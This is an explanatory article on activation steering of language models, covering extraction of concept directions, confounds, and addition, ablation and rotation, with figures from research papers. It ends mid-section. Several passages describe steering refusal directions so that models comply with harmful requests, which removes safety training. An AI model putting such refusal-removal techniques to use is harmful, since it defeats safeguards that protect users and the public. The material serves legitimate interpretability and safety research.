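# Steering language models along concept directions to adjust refusal, hallucination and tone

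## What it means to control a model through its internal representations

Activation steering is a technique for changing how a language model behaves after training. A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. For each prediction, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, and some patterns in those numbers go along with behaviours that people care about, such as refusing a request, inventing a fact or flattering the user. Steering adds or subtracts one of those patterns while the model is writing, without changing the parameters it learned in training. If this works well enough, which is far from certain, a developer could use a handful of settings to adjust how often a model refuses, how often it makes things up and how it sounds.

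### Tokens, layers and activations

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass each list through a stack of layers, often several dozen. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes how each layer reads the list, does its computation (partly by drawing on earlier tokens) and adds the result to the list. Because each layer adds to the list rather than replacing it, every token has one running total, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

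An activation is the list of numbers a model produces for one token at one layer. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran early steering experiments on GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model whose activations each hold 1,600 numbers. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. Training sets them, and they then stay the same whatever the user types, while the activations are new for every prompt. GPT-2-XL has 1.5 billion weights, which is small compared with the 175 billion in GPT-3 and 405 billion in the largest Llama 3.1 reported by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*.

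### A concept as a direction

The 1,600 numbers in an activation can be treated as coordinates, so each activation is a point in a space with 1,600 dimensions. A direction is a way of moving through that space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) repeats a classic example from older models that gave each word a list of numbers. Adding a fixed male-to-female vector to the list for "king" gives a result close to the list for "queen", and adding the same vector to the list for "man" gives a result close to the list for "woman".

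The linear representation hypothesis extends this to whole language models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, defines it as the claim that these models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space, and cites work that found directions for place, time and the truth of a statement. If the claim holds for a concept, an observer can estimate how much of the concept is present by measuring how far an activation lies along its direction, and anyone who can edit the activation can push it further along that direction.

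The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which every concept is a direction, looks false. Lee and colleagues point to work on GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B in which the days of the week lie on a circle. The weak version, on which some concepts are directions, has many supporting cases but is very hard to refute, so it gives little reason to expect that the next concept someone tries will be a direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses.

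A small change in how researchers define a concept can determine whether they find a direction for it. In one case from the survey, researchers tried to read the board position out of a model that had learned the game Othello. A simple linear classifier trained to separate black stones from white was only 62 to 75% accurate, but one trained to separate "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear representation only has a definite meaning for a particular model, location in the model, definition of the concept and dataset. "Refusal is a direction" is therefore shorthand for the claim that refusal, as a particular set of examples defines it, is a direction at a particular layer of a particular model. Researchers have to check that claim again whenever the examples, layer or model change.

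### Adding a direction

The basic steering formula is:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's activation at some layer, v is the steering vector, α is the strength, and h′ is the activation passed to the next layer in place of h. The steering vector is the direction for the behaviour, which researchers usually compute by comparing activations on examples with and without the behaviour. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour, a negative α pushes it away, and an α of zero leaves h unchanged.

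If an activation h had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and α = 2, then h′ = h + αv would be (3.2, 0.6, 0.5). Because this v has length 1, the activation's position along v rises by exactly α, from 0.4 to 2.4. The later layers receive no separate signal marking the change, so they compute on h′ just as they would have computed on h.

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) told Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, that people should eat only dessert for all meals, and asked for its opinion. When they added a sycophancy vector at layer 13 with a strength of 2, the model called the diet a great idea. With a strength of −2, it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar and fat. They added the vector at every token after the user's prompt, so it affected the whole answer.

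One weakness of the formula is that it adds the same amount whatever h already contains. An activation that starts at 0.4 along v ends at 2.4, and one that starts at 4 ends at 6. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) objects that the strength alone may not determine how the model behaves, because the method does not account for how much of the behaviour is already present.

### Origins

Most of this work dates from 2023, but researchers had shifted image generators along a direction for smiling by 2016, and Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from a language model in 2022, running a separate optimisation for each vector. In June 2023 Li and colleagues published inference-time intervention, which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads, the components of a layer that carry information between tokens. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions,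 it raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. In August Turner and colleagues published activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts. Subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and adding the difference to the residual stream makes the model's continuations affectionate. In October *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named the wider field and treated reading a concept and controlling it as parts of the same research programme. At the end of the year Panickssery and colleagues published contrastive activation addition, which averages over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. They tested it on seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy.

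### Prompt, activations or weights

After pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text, a developer can intervene in three main places.

The easiest way to control a model is through its prompt. A developer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, which the model reads before every conversation. These instructions can have large effects, including unwanted ones. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found in *XSTest* that Llama 2 70B Chat fully refused 38% of a set of harmless questions with Meta's original system prompt and 14% without it.

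Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of the desired behaviour, which can change billions of its weights. The changes apply to every user until someone trains or loads another version.

Steering edits a model's activations, leaving the weights alone and taking up no room in the prompt. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) note in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* that a developer can switch it on or off, or change its strength, for each request. Unlike prompting, which anyone can do, steering requires either running the model or using a provider that exposes the controls.

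### The proposal and its four tests

Under this proposal, a developer would control each behaviour by setting one number, the strength at which a stored vector is applied. In GPT-2-XL, each vector would have 1,600 numbers, whereas full fine-tuning adjusts 1.5 billion weights. Wehner and colleagues write of giving users "knobs". After reviewing more than 130 papers, they say that before such methods are usable in practice, the methods need, among other things, to become more reliable, get better at steering several concepts at once, work better on inputs unlike those used to build the vector, and better preserve general capabilities.

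For a knob to deserve the name, four things have to be true.

1. Each control moves its behaviour predictably. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) sets out the minimum: adding the direction should bring the behaviour on, and removing it should suppress it. Even that can fail. In Llama 2 13B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues measured an average probability of 0.63 for the sycophantic answer to multiple-choice questions without steering, and 0.60 after adding the sycophancy vector. That is a small move, in the wrong direction.
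2. Each control leaves other behaviours alone. There is a structural reason to worry here. Models appear to pack in more concepts than they have dimensions, an idea known as superposition, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) shows mathematically that the number can be exponentially larger than the number of neurons. That many directions cannot all be at right angles, so a push along one is partly a push along others. Bartoszcze and colleagues add that stacked interventions may amplify or cancel each other.
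3. Each control works across prompts. A developer tunes the strength on some questions and the users ask different ones.
4. The controls are worth using beside fine-tuning. Low cost alone will not carry this. Panickssery and colleagues needed under five minutes on one graphics processor to produce a vector for Llama 2 7B Chat, and ten minutes on two to fine-tune the same model on 1,000 examples. Neither is a serious expense, so the case has to rest on better results or on the freedom to change a setting at any moment.

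### Calibrating a behaviour

Behavioural calibration means adjusting a model until a behaviour occurs at a chosen rate or strength, for example until it refuses no more than 2% of harmless questions. The steering strength, α, is not itself a measure of behaviour, and developers mostly find it by trial and error, as *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) acknowledges. Too little has no useful effect, too much damages the output, and the right value differs from case to case.

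Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a calibrated control in *Persona Dosing*. They replaced the fixed vector with a small trained network that has an adjustable strength, measured how strongly a trait came through at several settings, and fitted a rising curve to find the setting for a requested score. For sycophancy in Qwen3-8B, requests for 20, 40, 60 and 80 points out of 100 produced averages of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5 on questions not used in the fitting. The accuracy is decent, but the range is weaker. Across seven traits in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, between 14 and 22 of the 28 requested scores per model could be achieved.

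"Behavioral calibration" has a second meaning in the literature. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use it for a model that answers only when its chance of being right exceeds a stated threshold. A model can meet that standard without anyone setting the rate of any behavior.

### Refusal needs two measures

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, often disguised, that the model complies with. A lower rate is safer, but the rate is of little use on its own because a model that refuses every request scores zero.

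A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a running program. The question is harmless, but it shares the word "kill" with questions about killing a person. Steering a model towards refusal may make it refuse both kinds of question, while steering it towards compliance may make it answer both. To be helpful and safe, the model should answer the programmer and refuse someone who wants to kill a person, but changing a single refusal setting shifts both responses together unless the model separates the two cases well.

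Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, usually ones that resemble harmful ones. Röttger and colleagues built XSTest to measure it, with 250 safe prompts of ten types, including the Python example, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. They attribute over-refusal to models reacting too strongly to particular words. The test needs both sets because a model that rarely refuses anything will do well on the safe prompts alone. In their 2023 results, Mistral 7B Instruct fully refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts, but it also complied with more of the unsafe prompts than any other model tested.

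Ordinary tasks will not reveal the problem either. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of defences for language models that refine a whole answer over several passes, reports two safeguards that refused under 1% of standard science, mathematics and coding problems but raised refusals on XSTest by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points. The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses another model to judge each response, and counts polite explanations and changes of subject as refusals. A search for stock phrases might miss these.

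### Hallucination, abstention and general quality

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Hallucinations can contradict either the prompt or facts about the world, and a control might well reduce only one kind. Scoring can also be inaccurate because, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, the answer key may omit some correct answers.

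Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, while refusal means declining on grounds of harm, although the two can look alike. A model that always replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, so a lower hallucination rate is meaningful only alongside the number of questions the model still answers correctly. Most benchmarks obscure this tradeoff between avoiding hallucinations and giving correct answers. Kalai and colleagues show that when a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing is always the better policy.

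Two more measures help detect steering that works only by breaking the model. The first is coherence, which is whether the steered text is still fluent and on topic. Another model usually scores it. Jin and colleagues use a scale of 0 to 100 and require an average of at least 75. They chose settings that met this requirement on one set of questions, but in Llama-3.1-8B the settings for only one of three traits still met it on new questions.

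General capability is how well the model does at tasks unrelated to the behavior being controlled. Panickssery and colleagues tested it with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and found no significant effect from steering. They used ten questions per subject and reduced each question to two answer options. A test like this would detect a model that had stopped working, but it could easily miss a modest loss in reasoning or long-form writing.

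## Extracting a direction for a behaviour

Researchers usually compute the steering vector as a difference in means, which is the average activation over text that shows the behaviour minus the average over text that does not. Most problems come from the choice of examples, because the subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the two sets, including unintended ones.

### From a description to a vector

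Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) automates the procedure. A developer names a trait and describes it in ordinary language, for example by defining sycophancy as insincere flattery. The software generates prompts that draw out opposite behaviours, and the model under study answers them. The persona vector is the difference in activations between answers that show the trait and answers that do not. Chen's team extracted vectors from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate.

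In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) ran their own version of this pipeline, described below, on 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b.

1. Describe the trait and write two opposed instructions, one that tells the model to show it and one that tells it not to.
2. Write questions that give the trait room to appear. Zeng and colleagues used 40 per trait. One of the questions for evil asks what to do after finding a neighbour's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside.
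3. Have the model answer under each instruction.
4. Record the residual stream at one layer for every token of an answer and average over the tokens, so that each answer yields one activation.
5. Average the activations of the answers with the trait, do the same for the answers without it, and subtract.
6. Add the vector at several strengths while the model answers with no persona instruction, and have a judge model score each answer for the trait from 0 to 100.

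The last step is the expensive one. Zeng and colleagues put an exhaustive search over layers and strengths at around 10 GPU-hours per trait.

The pipeline can also fail at step 3. When the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, gpt-oss-20b refused to produce any examples, which left nothing to average. Zeng and colleagues solved this by extracting the vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model and transferring it to the original. Without such a variant, the method works only for behaviours that a model will perform on request, which is a problem for developers who want to suppress a behaviour that appears only unprompted.

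### A worked example

Suppose each activation had only three numbers. If the average activation is (2.0, 1.5, 0.2) over sycophantic answers and (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) over the others, the direction is the difference, (1.5, 1.0, 0). The third coordinate cancels because it is the same in both averages. Researchers use contrast pairs to get this cancellation. When both answers in a pair address the same question, the question's topic contributes about equally to each average and mostly cancels.

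Suppose that the second coordinate tracks only answer length, and that the sycophantic answers happened to be longer. Adding the vector would make the model wordier as well as more flattering, with 1.0 unit of length for every 1.5 units of sycophancy. If the developer collects the examples again with matched lengths, the second coordinate cancels too and the direction becomes (1.5, 0, 0). The cosine of the angle between the old and new directions is 1.5 / √(1.5² + 1.0²), or 0.83, so matching the lengths turns the direction by about 34 degrees. The developer might not notice the problem from a sycophancy score, since both vectors move the first coordinate by the same amount.

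Length is not always a confound. One of the 53 traits is loquacity, and matching lengths there would delete the behaviour itself.

### Where to read the activations

Zeng and colleagues average over the tokens of the answer. Another common choice is the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the request but generated nothing. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) uses this token for refusal. The answer then only determines whether an example is grouped with the refused requests or the answered ones. Since the refused requests are harmful and the answered ones are harmless, the resulting vector may represent "this request looks harmful" as much as "decline". Bodin and colleagues cite work suggesting that models can represent the two separately.

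Averaging over the answer has a different weakness. The instruction to flatter is still in the context while the model writes, so some of the difference may come from the instruction itself rather than from flattering. Testing the vector on prompts without the instruction, as in step 6, partly guards against this.

Most researchers choose a layer in the middle of the model or a little later. Zeng and colleagues found that layer 20 was most often the best in Qwen3-8B.

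Two measurements that take little compute can warn of an unreliable vector before anyone generates a steered answer. Bodin and colleagues cite earlier findings that a vector steers more reliably when the two sets of activations are well separated and when the differences within pairs point in similar directions. If the differences vary widely in direction, their average describes few of the pairs. The final check has to use prompts that were not used in the extraction, because a vector that has picked up a quirk of its examples will also appear to work on other examples with the same quirk.

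### Removing confounds

A developer can match lengths once someone has noticed that length is a confound. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to remove confounds that nobody has identified. The method, contrastive covariance steering, needs labelled examples of several concepts rather than one.

It starts with the average activation for the target concept, minus the average of all the concepts' averages. This first step is grand-mean centering. The method then looks for directions along which the target's examples spread widely around that common centre while the other concepts' examples do not. If S is the matrix that records how a concept's activations spread, the method computes

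A = S(target) − r × average S(other concepts)

where r sets how heavily to penalise spread that the other concepts share. It keeps the leading eigenvectors of A, which are the directions where the target stands out most, and projects the centred difference onto them. A topic that varies within every concept's examples produces spread everywhere, so the projection discards it.

To test this, Xenos and colleagues deliberately introduced a confound. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, sorted the instructions into five topics, and built two datasets of equal size. The balanced dataset kept the natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the skewed dataset came from a single topic. With centering alone, the steering score fell from 0.565 on the balanced data to 0.306 on the skewed data, a loss of 46%. The full method scored 0.543 on the skewed data, 12% below its own balanced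 score. An oracle version, in which the researchers removed the known topic direction by hand, scored 0.583.

The vectors' angles to the topic direction fit the explanation. The centred vector built from skewed data was about 32 degrees from that direction, so it was largely a topic vector. The projected vector was nearly perpendicular to it, at about 86 degrees.

The scale runs from 0 to 2, so even the oracle steered rather weakly. Balancing the topics almost fully restored the simple method's performance. Projection seems most useful for confounds that a developer cannot identify or balance.

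In the main comparison, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the method beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark when its settings were tuned for each concept. With fixed settings on Gemma, it still led clearly on AxBench, scoring 0.70 against 0.53 for the next best method, but on personality traits it scored 76.5 out of 100, slightly below the 77.2 of plain difference in means.

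### Using the model's own training examples

Genesis steering, proposed by Bodin and colleagues, still uses difference in means but takes its examples from the data that taught the model the behaviour. This suits refusal well, because safety fine-tuning data often contain the two sets of examples needed, harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with answers.

Bodin and colleagues give a theoretical argument for using the difference in means. They assume that the training activations form an elliptical cloud and that a flat boundary, perpendicular to one of the cloud's principal axes, separates refusing from complying. They prove that the difference in means is then perpendicular to the boundary, so steering along it takes the smallest push to cross. Real activations may or may not meet these assumptions.

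They tested the idea on Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data are public, and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model but undisclosed fine-tuning data. They extracted each vector from 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers. A vector's score is the share of prompts for which it could flip the model's response at some tested strength without wrecking the output. This share is averaged over two tests, one flipping refusal to compliance on harmful requests and the other flipping compliance to refusal on harmless ones.

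| Source of examples | In Tülu's fine-tuning data? | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| CoCoNot, part left out | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| CoCoNot, part included | Yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

Bodin and colleagues conclude that a model's own training data yield stronger vectors, but the table supports this only weakly. HH-RLHF, an outside dataset, scores higher than two of the three training datasets. The two parts of CoCoNot, which offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison, have level scores, although Tülu was trained on only one of them. The ranking is also much the same in Llama, which is not known to have been trained on any of these datasets. Some datasets seem to produce better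 vectors whether or not the model was trained on them. The spread in scores from 0.730 to 0.990 is still good evidence that the choice of examples matters a great deal, since the extraction method was identical throughout.

Because most developers of open-weight models do not publish their fine-tuning data, Bodin and colleagues estimate which candidate examples a model was probably trained on. They rank the examples using statistics such as the probability the model assigns to each response, and keep the top-ranked ones. Compared with random selections of the same size, the chosen examples did about as well on Tülu and worse on Llama.

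### Alternatives to difference in means

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) lists difference in means, principal components, linear regression, logistic regression and the recursive feature machine as ways to extract a direction. Sparse autoencoders and direct optimisation are other options.

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. The main reason to use it is that it can work without labels, but the largest variation may reflect the topic rather than the behaviour. The direction also has no inherent sign, so someone has to work out which way along it increases the behaviour.

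Studies disagree on how well it steers, partly because the same name is used for several procedures. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, applied it to the differences within pairs and got no valid programs when steering Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to translate Python into JavaScript. Xenos and colleagues applied it to the target concept's activations alone, and it scored 0.49 on AxBench in Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.41 for difference in means.

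A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts from an activation whether the behaviour is present, and its weights form the direction. Probes are the natural choice for detection, but a direction that detects a behaviour won't necessarily steer it, because the feature that best separates two groups may not be the one that turns one into the other. Beaglehole and colleagues give the example of English and Chinese, which can be told apart by their characters alone, so there is no obvious reason why a direction that separates them should make a model translate. Such directions do produce translation in their experiments, and they call the link between detection and steering an open question.

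The recursive feature machine, which the same team uses, starts from a nonlinear predictor of the concept. For each training example, the algorithm computes the gradient g, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation would alter the prediction most. It combines the gradients into a matrix,

M = average of g gᵀ

then uses M to emphasise the most informative directions when it refits the predictor, and repeats. The leading eigenvector of the final M, the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive overall, becomes the steering vector. The team computes one for each layer.

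On the Python task, the recursive feature machine scored highest, and linear and logistic regression also beat difference in means. GPT-4o rated the programs. The team ran 15 of those with top marks by hand, and 14 worked. On translation between human languages, all the methods scored about the same, so the more complex method may only help on harder targets. The recursive feature machine also accepts graded labels, which difference in means does not. The team used product reviews with one to five stars to learn a sentiment direction that could produce lukewarm reviews as well as glowing and scathing ones, which is closer to calibrated control.

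*Science* published this work in February 2026. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the researchers steered 512 concepts in five classes, including fears, moods and locations. That number is impressive, though making a model talk about a place is probably easier than controlling how often it refuses. Finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 training samples and under a minute on one A100 graphics processor. The researchers could not test closed commercial models such as Claude.

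A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a very large set of directions and rebuilds each activation from a small number of them. Researchers then search this set for a direction that matches the behaviour. This method is useful when they do not know in advance which concepts to contrast, but training the autoencoder takes far more compute than averaging a few hundred activations, and the set may not contain a direction for the desired behaviour. Neither Beaglehole and colleagues nor Xenos and colleagues include sparse autoencoders in their comparisons.

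Finally, a developer can learn a direction by optimisation, adjusting it until the model produces the desired outputs. This makes sense when good target outputs exist and steering is the only aim. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares directions from the recursive feature machine with single directions learned by two fine-tuning methods, LoRA and ReFT. Across 11 tasks, the recursive feature machine's directions were reliable for both detecting concepts and steering, while the directions learned by fine-tuning were mainly good for steering.

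Difference in means is still the sensible default for a first attempt at most behaviours. Only the token and the layer need tuning, and when the method fails, the cause is often visible in the examples.

### Two checks for causation

A direction can correlate with a behaviour without helping to cause it, so at a minimum, adding the direction should induce the behaviour and removing it should suppress the behaviour. The first test shows that the direction is sufficient to cause the behaviour, and the second shows that the behaviour depends on it.

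To remove a direction, researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

where u is the direction scaled to length 1. With u = (1, 0, 0), an activation of (2.0, 1.5, 0.2) becomes (0, 1.5, 0.2). Subtracting a fixed multiple of the vector is a looser version of the same test, since it can overshoot and push the model towards the opposite behaviour.

Anthropic reports that adding the persona vectors made the models discuss unethical acts, flatter users and invent facts. After the researchers fine-tuned models on data that instilled these traits, subtracting the vectors reduced the traits but also somewhat reduced the models' general ability.

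A vector can produce a behaviour when added, which passes the first check, but fail the second because suppressing it does little to reduce the behaviour. This may happen when the model has several routes to the same behaviour and the vector affects only one. Such a vector could still be used to increase a behaviour, but a developer who wants less hallucination needs to run the second check.

It is not obvious why a vector averaged over text that already shows a trait should cause the trait in new text. The team's forum summary, also titled *Persona vectors*, leaves the mechanism open but suggests that a persona persists over many tokens, so signs of it in recent tokens predict more of it in later ones.

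### Why a working direction may not be "the" concept

Passing both checks does not show that a vector is the model's only representation of a concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that no experiment on outputs could show this, because many different vectors have the same effect.

In their argument, a small push αv to the activation changes the model's output scores by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of sensitivities of the output to the activation. If J sends some nonzero vector w to zero, then J(v + w) = Jv, so steering with v + w gives approximately the same output as steering with v. The same holds for any multiple of w, so there are infinitely many equivalent steering vectors.

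The proof only covers small pushes, where the linear approximation holds. J also varies from prompt to prompt, so a w that makes no difference on one prompt may matter on another.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits, including formality, sentiment and truthfulness. They added random vectors at right angles to v and compared how classifiers scored the resulting text. The scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. They also found that the cosines between difference-in-means vectors and principal-component vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, so some pairs pointed in partly opposite directions, yet the trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

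These results are limited evidence of the vectors' effects, because two steered texts would also score alike if neither vector did much. In a test on different kinds of prompts, the gap in scores reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this gap to noisy classifiers.

In Qwen, steering for formality moved the raw next-token scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. The classifier may have rated the text equally formal, but the added vector substantially changed the model's output scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that this second shift was only about 0.7 times as large as the shift from replacing the steering vector v with a random vector. Geometry alone predicts that ratio, because replacing one vector with a perpendicular one of equal length is a change √2 times as large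 as adding the second vector to the first, and 1/√2 is 0.71. In Llama the ratios were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, which is better evidence that the model partly ignores some directions.

A vector that steers a behaviour well is a usable control, but its success does not show that it is the concept's only location. This matters most when a developer also uses the vector to measure the behaviour. In the three-number example, suppose that the later layers ignore the third coordinate. The vectors (1.5, 1.0, 0) and (1.5, 1.0, 5.0) would then steer identically but give different measurements, because the second would give a high reading to any activation with a large third coordinate, whether or not the answer was sycophantic. A developer who wants to use a vector as a monitor therefore has to test it for that purpose on labelled examples.

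## Choosing the intervention and its strength

A developer with a working direction must choose how to change the activation and by how much. Besides adding the direction, the common choices are directional ablation, which removes the activation's component along the direction, and rotation, which turns the activation towards or away from the direction without changing its length. Conditional steering and activation capping use similar arithmetic but act only when an activation meets a set condition.

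### Addition, ablation and rotation

The table applies each operation to an invented activation, h = (3, 4, 2), with a direction u = (1, 0, 0) of length 1.

| Operation | What the developer sets | Result | Length of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (3, 4, 2) | 5.4 |
| Addition: h + αu | Any strength α, here 2 | (5, 4, 2) | 6.7 |
| Ablation: h − (h · u)u | Nothing | (0, 4, 2) | 4.5 |
| Rotation (formula below) | Any angle θ, here 180° | (−5, 0, 2) | 5.4 |

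Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, introduced this kind of rotation. It takes place in a flat plane inside activation space, and one axis of the plane is u. To get the other axis, s, they compute a separate direction at each layer, find the main way in which those directions vary, and keep the part of it at right angles to u. If q is the part of h that lies in the plane, the formula is

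h′ = h − q + |q|(cos θ · u + sin θ · s)

In the example, s is (0, 1, 0), so q is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. An angle of 0° puts all of that length along u and gives (5, 0, 2). An angle of 90° gives (0, 5, 2), which has no component along u, as after ablation. The third coordinate stays at 2 because it lies outside the plane.

It makes sense to keep the length fixed because Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all rescale activations to a standard length before the main computations in each layer, so those computations depend mostly on an activation's direction. Activations also get longer from layer to layer. Adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to an activation of length 20 turns it by 14 degrees, but if the activation has length 200, it turns by only 1.4 degrees. A strength tuned at one layer is therefore a poor guide to the right strength at another, while an angle is easier to carry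 over.

A developer can vary the strength of addition and rotation, whereas ablation normally removes the whole component along u. Someone could subtract only half of that component, but even full subtraction only reduces it to zero and never pushes the model towards the opposite behaviour.

Vu and Nguyen steered refusal in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, moving the angle θ around the full circle in steps of 10°. The models went from refusing harmful requests to complying with them and back to refusing. At angles in between, some responses redirected the user to something harmless, and others began reluctantly but then answered. Gemma-2-9B's behaviour changed the least. Rotating in a random plane had little or no effect in five of the six models, so the choice of plane matters.

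Rotation to a set angle also discards information, because activations that pointed in different directions within the plane all end up pointing the same way. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) gives this as the reason that rotation at a single layer changed sycophancy, which varies more by degree than refusal does, by an average of only 2.2 percentage points. Using a single layer may also have contributed, since Vu and Nguyen rotated activations at every layer.

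### One layer or many

A vector added at one layer stays in the residual stream, where all later layers can read it. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) added refusal vectors at a single layer (layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B, 12 in Llama 3.2 3B and 20 in Qwen3-8B) and found that about a tenth of the connections between later components were enough to recover 85% of the effect. When they froze the attention scores, which set how much each token draws on each earlier one, steering lost only 8.83% of its performance. The vector mostly changes the information that tokens pass along and has little effect on which tokens the model attends to.

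Vectors added at several layers accumulate in the residual stream. Adding the same vector at strength 1 in ten successive layers adds a total of ten times that vector, not counting any changes the intervening layers make in response. A strength that works well at one layer may therefore be far too high when applied at ten layers.

Steering every layer also disturbs layers where the direction has no clear connection to the behaviour. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) rotate activations only at layers where the average harmful prompt and the average harmless prompt fall on opposite sides of zero along the direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, this excludes the early layers, where both averages are near zero. They tested eight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters and tracked perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. Perplexity never crossed their warning threshold at any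 angle when they steered only the selected layers, but it often did when they steered every layer, especially in the smallest models. The selective method also ranked first or second in all eight models for how strongly it changed refusal on one of the main tests. These results may not be due to layer choice alone, because Dang and Ngo also changed the rotation so that it turns each activation by the same angle instead of moving them all to the same final angle.

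### Prompt tokens or generated tokens

Steering only the prompt's last tokens directly affects the first word of the answer, but it affects later words only through attention to those tokens. Steering every generated token applies the change throughout the answer. Panickssery and colleagues steered every token after the user's prompt, and Cheng and colleagues steered the prompt's tokens as well.

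Whether to steer only at the end of the prompt or at every token probably depends on the behaviour. Vu and Nguyen cite work suggesting that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so steering at the end of the prompt could change refusal considerably. Tone has to last for the whole answer, which favours steering every token.

Steering more tokens can also break more outputs. *Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared steering every input token with steering only the last, in agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering every token led to fewer harmful actions than steering only the last (16.7% against 26.2%) but far more broken outputs (28.3% against 2.4%). In Qwen-2.5-7B, both rates were the same with either method.

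### Why a moderate push can pay

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, offer a theory of how much to push when using addition. They measure alignment as the probability of a well-behaved response minus the probability of a badly behaved one, so it runs from −1 to 1. Helpfulness is the probability of a correct answer to a question that has nothing to do with the steered behaviour. As strength increases from zero, alignment rises linearly, while helpfulness falls quadratically. The theory needs three assumptions:

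1. The change to the final layer's activation grows in proportion to the strength.
2. That change favours every well-behaved next token over every badly behaved one by at least some margin, Δ.
3. On unrelated questions, the change is random with respect to the likeliest tokens, so it is no more likely to favour a wrong answer than the right one.

The gain is linear because, for the steered behaviour, all the pushes work in the same direction. Doubling the strength roughly doubles the shift.

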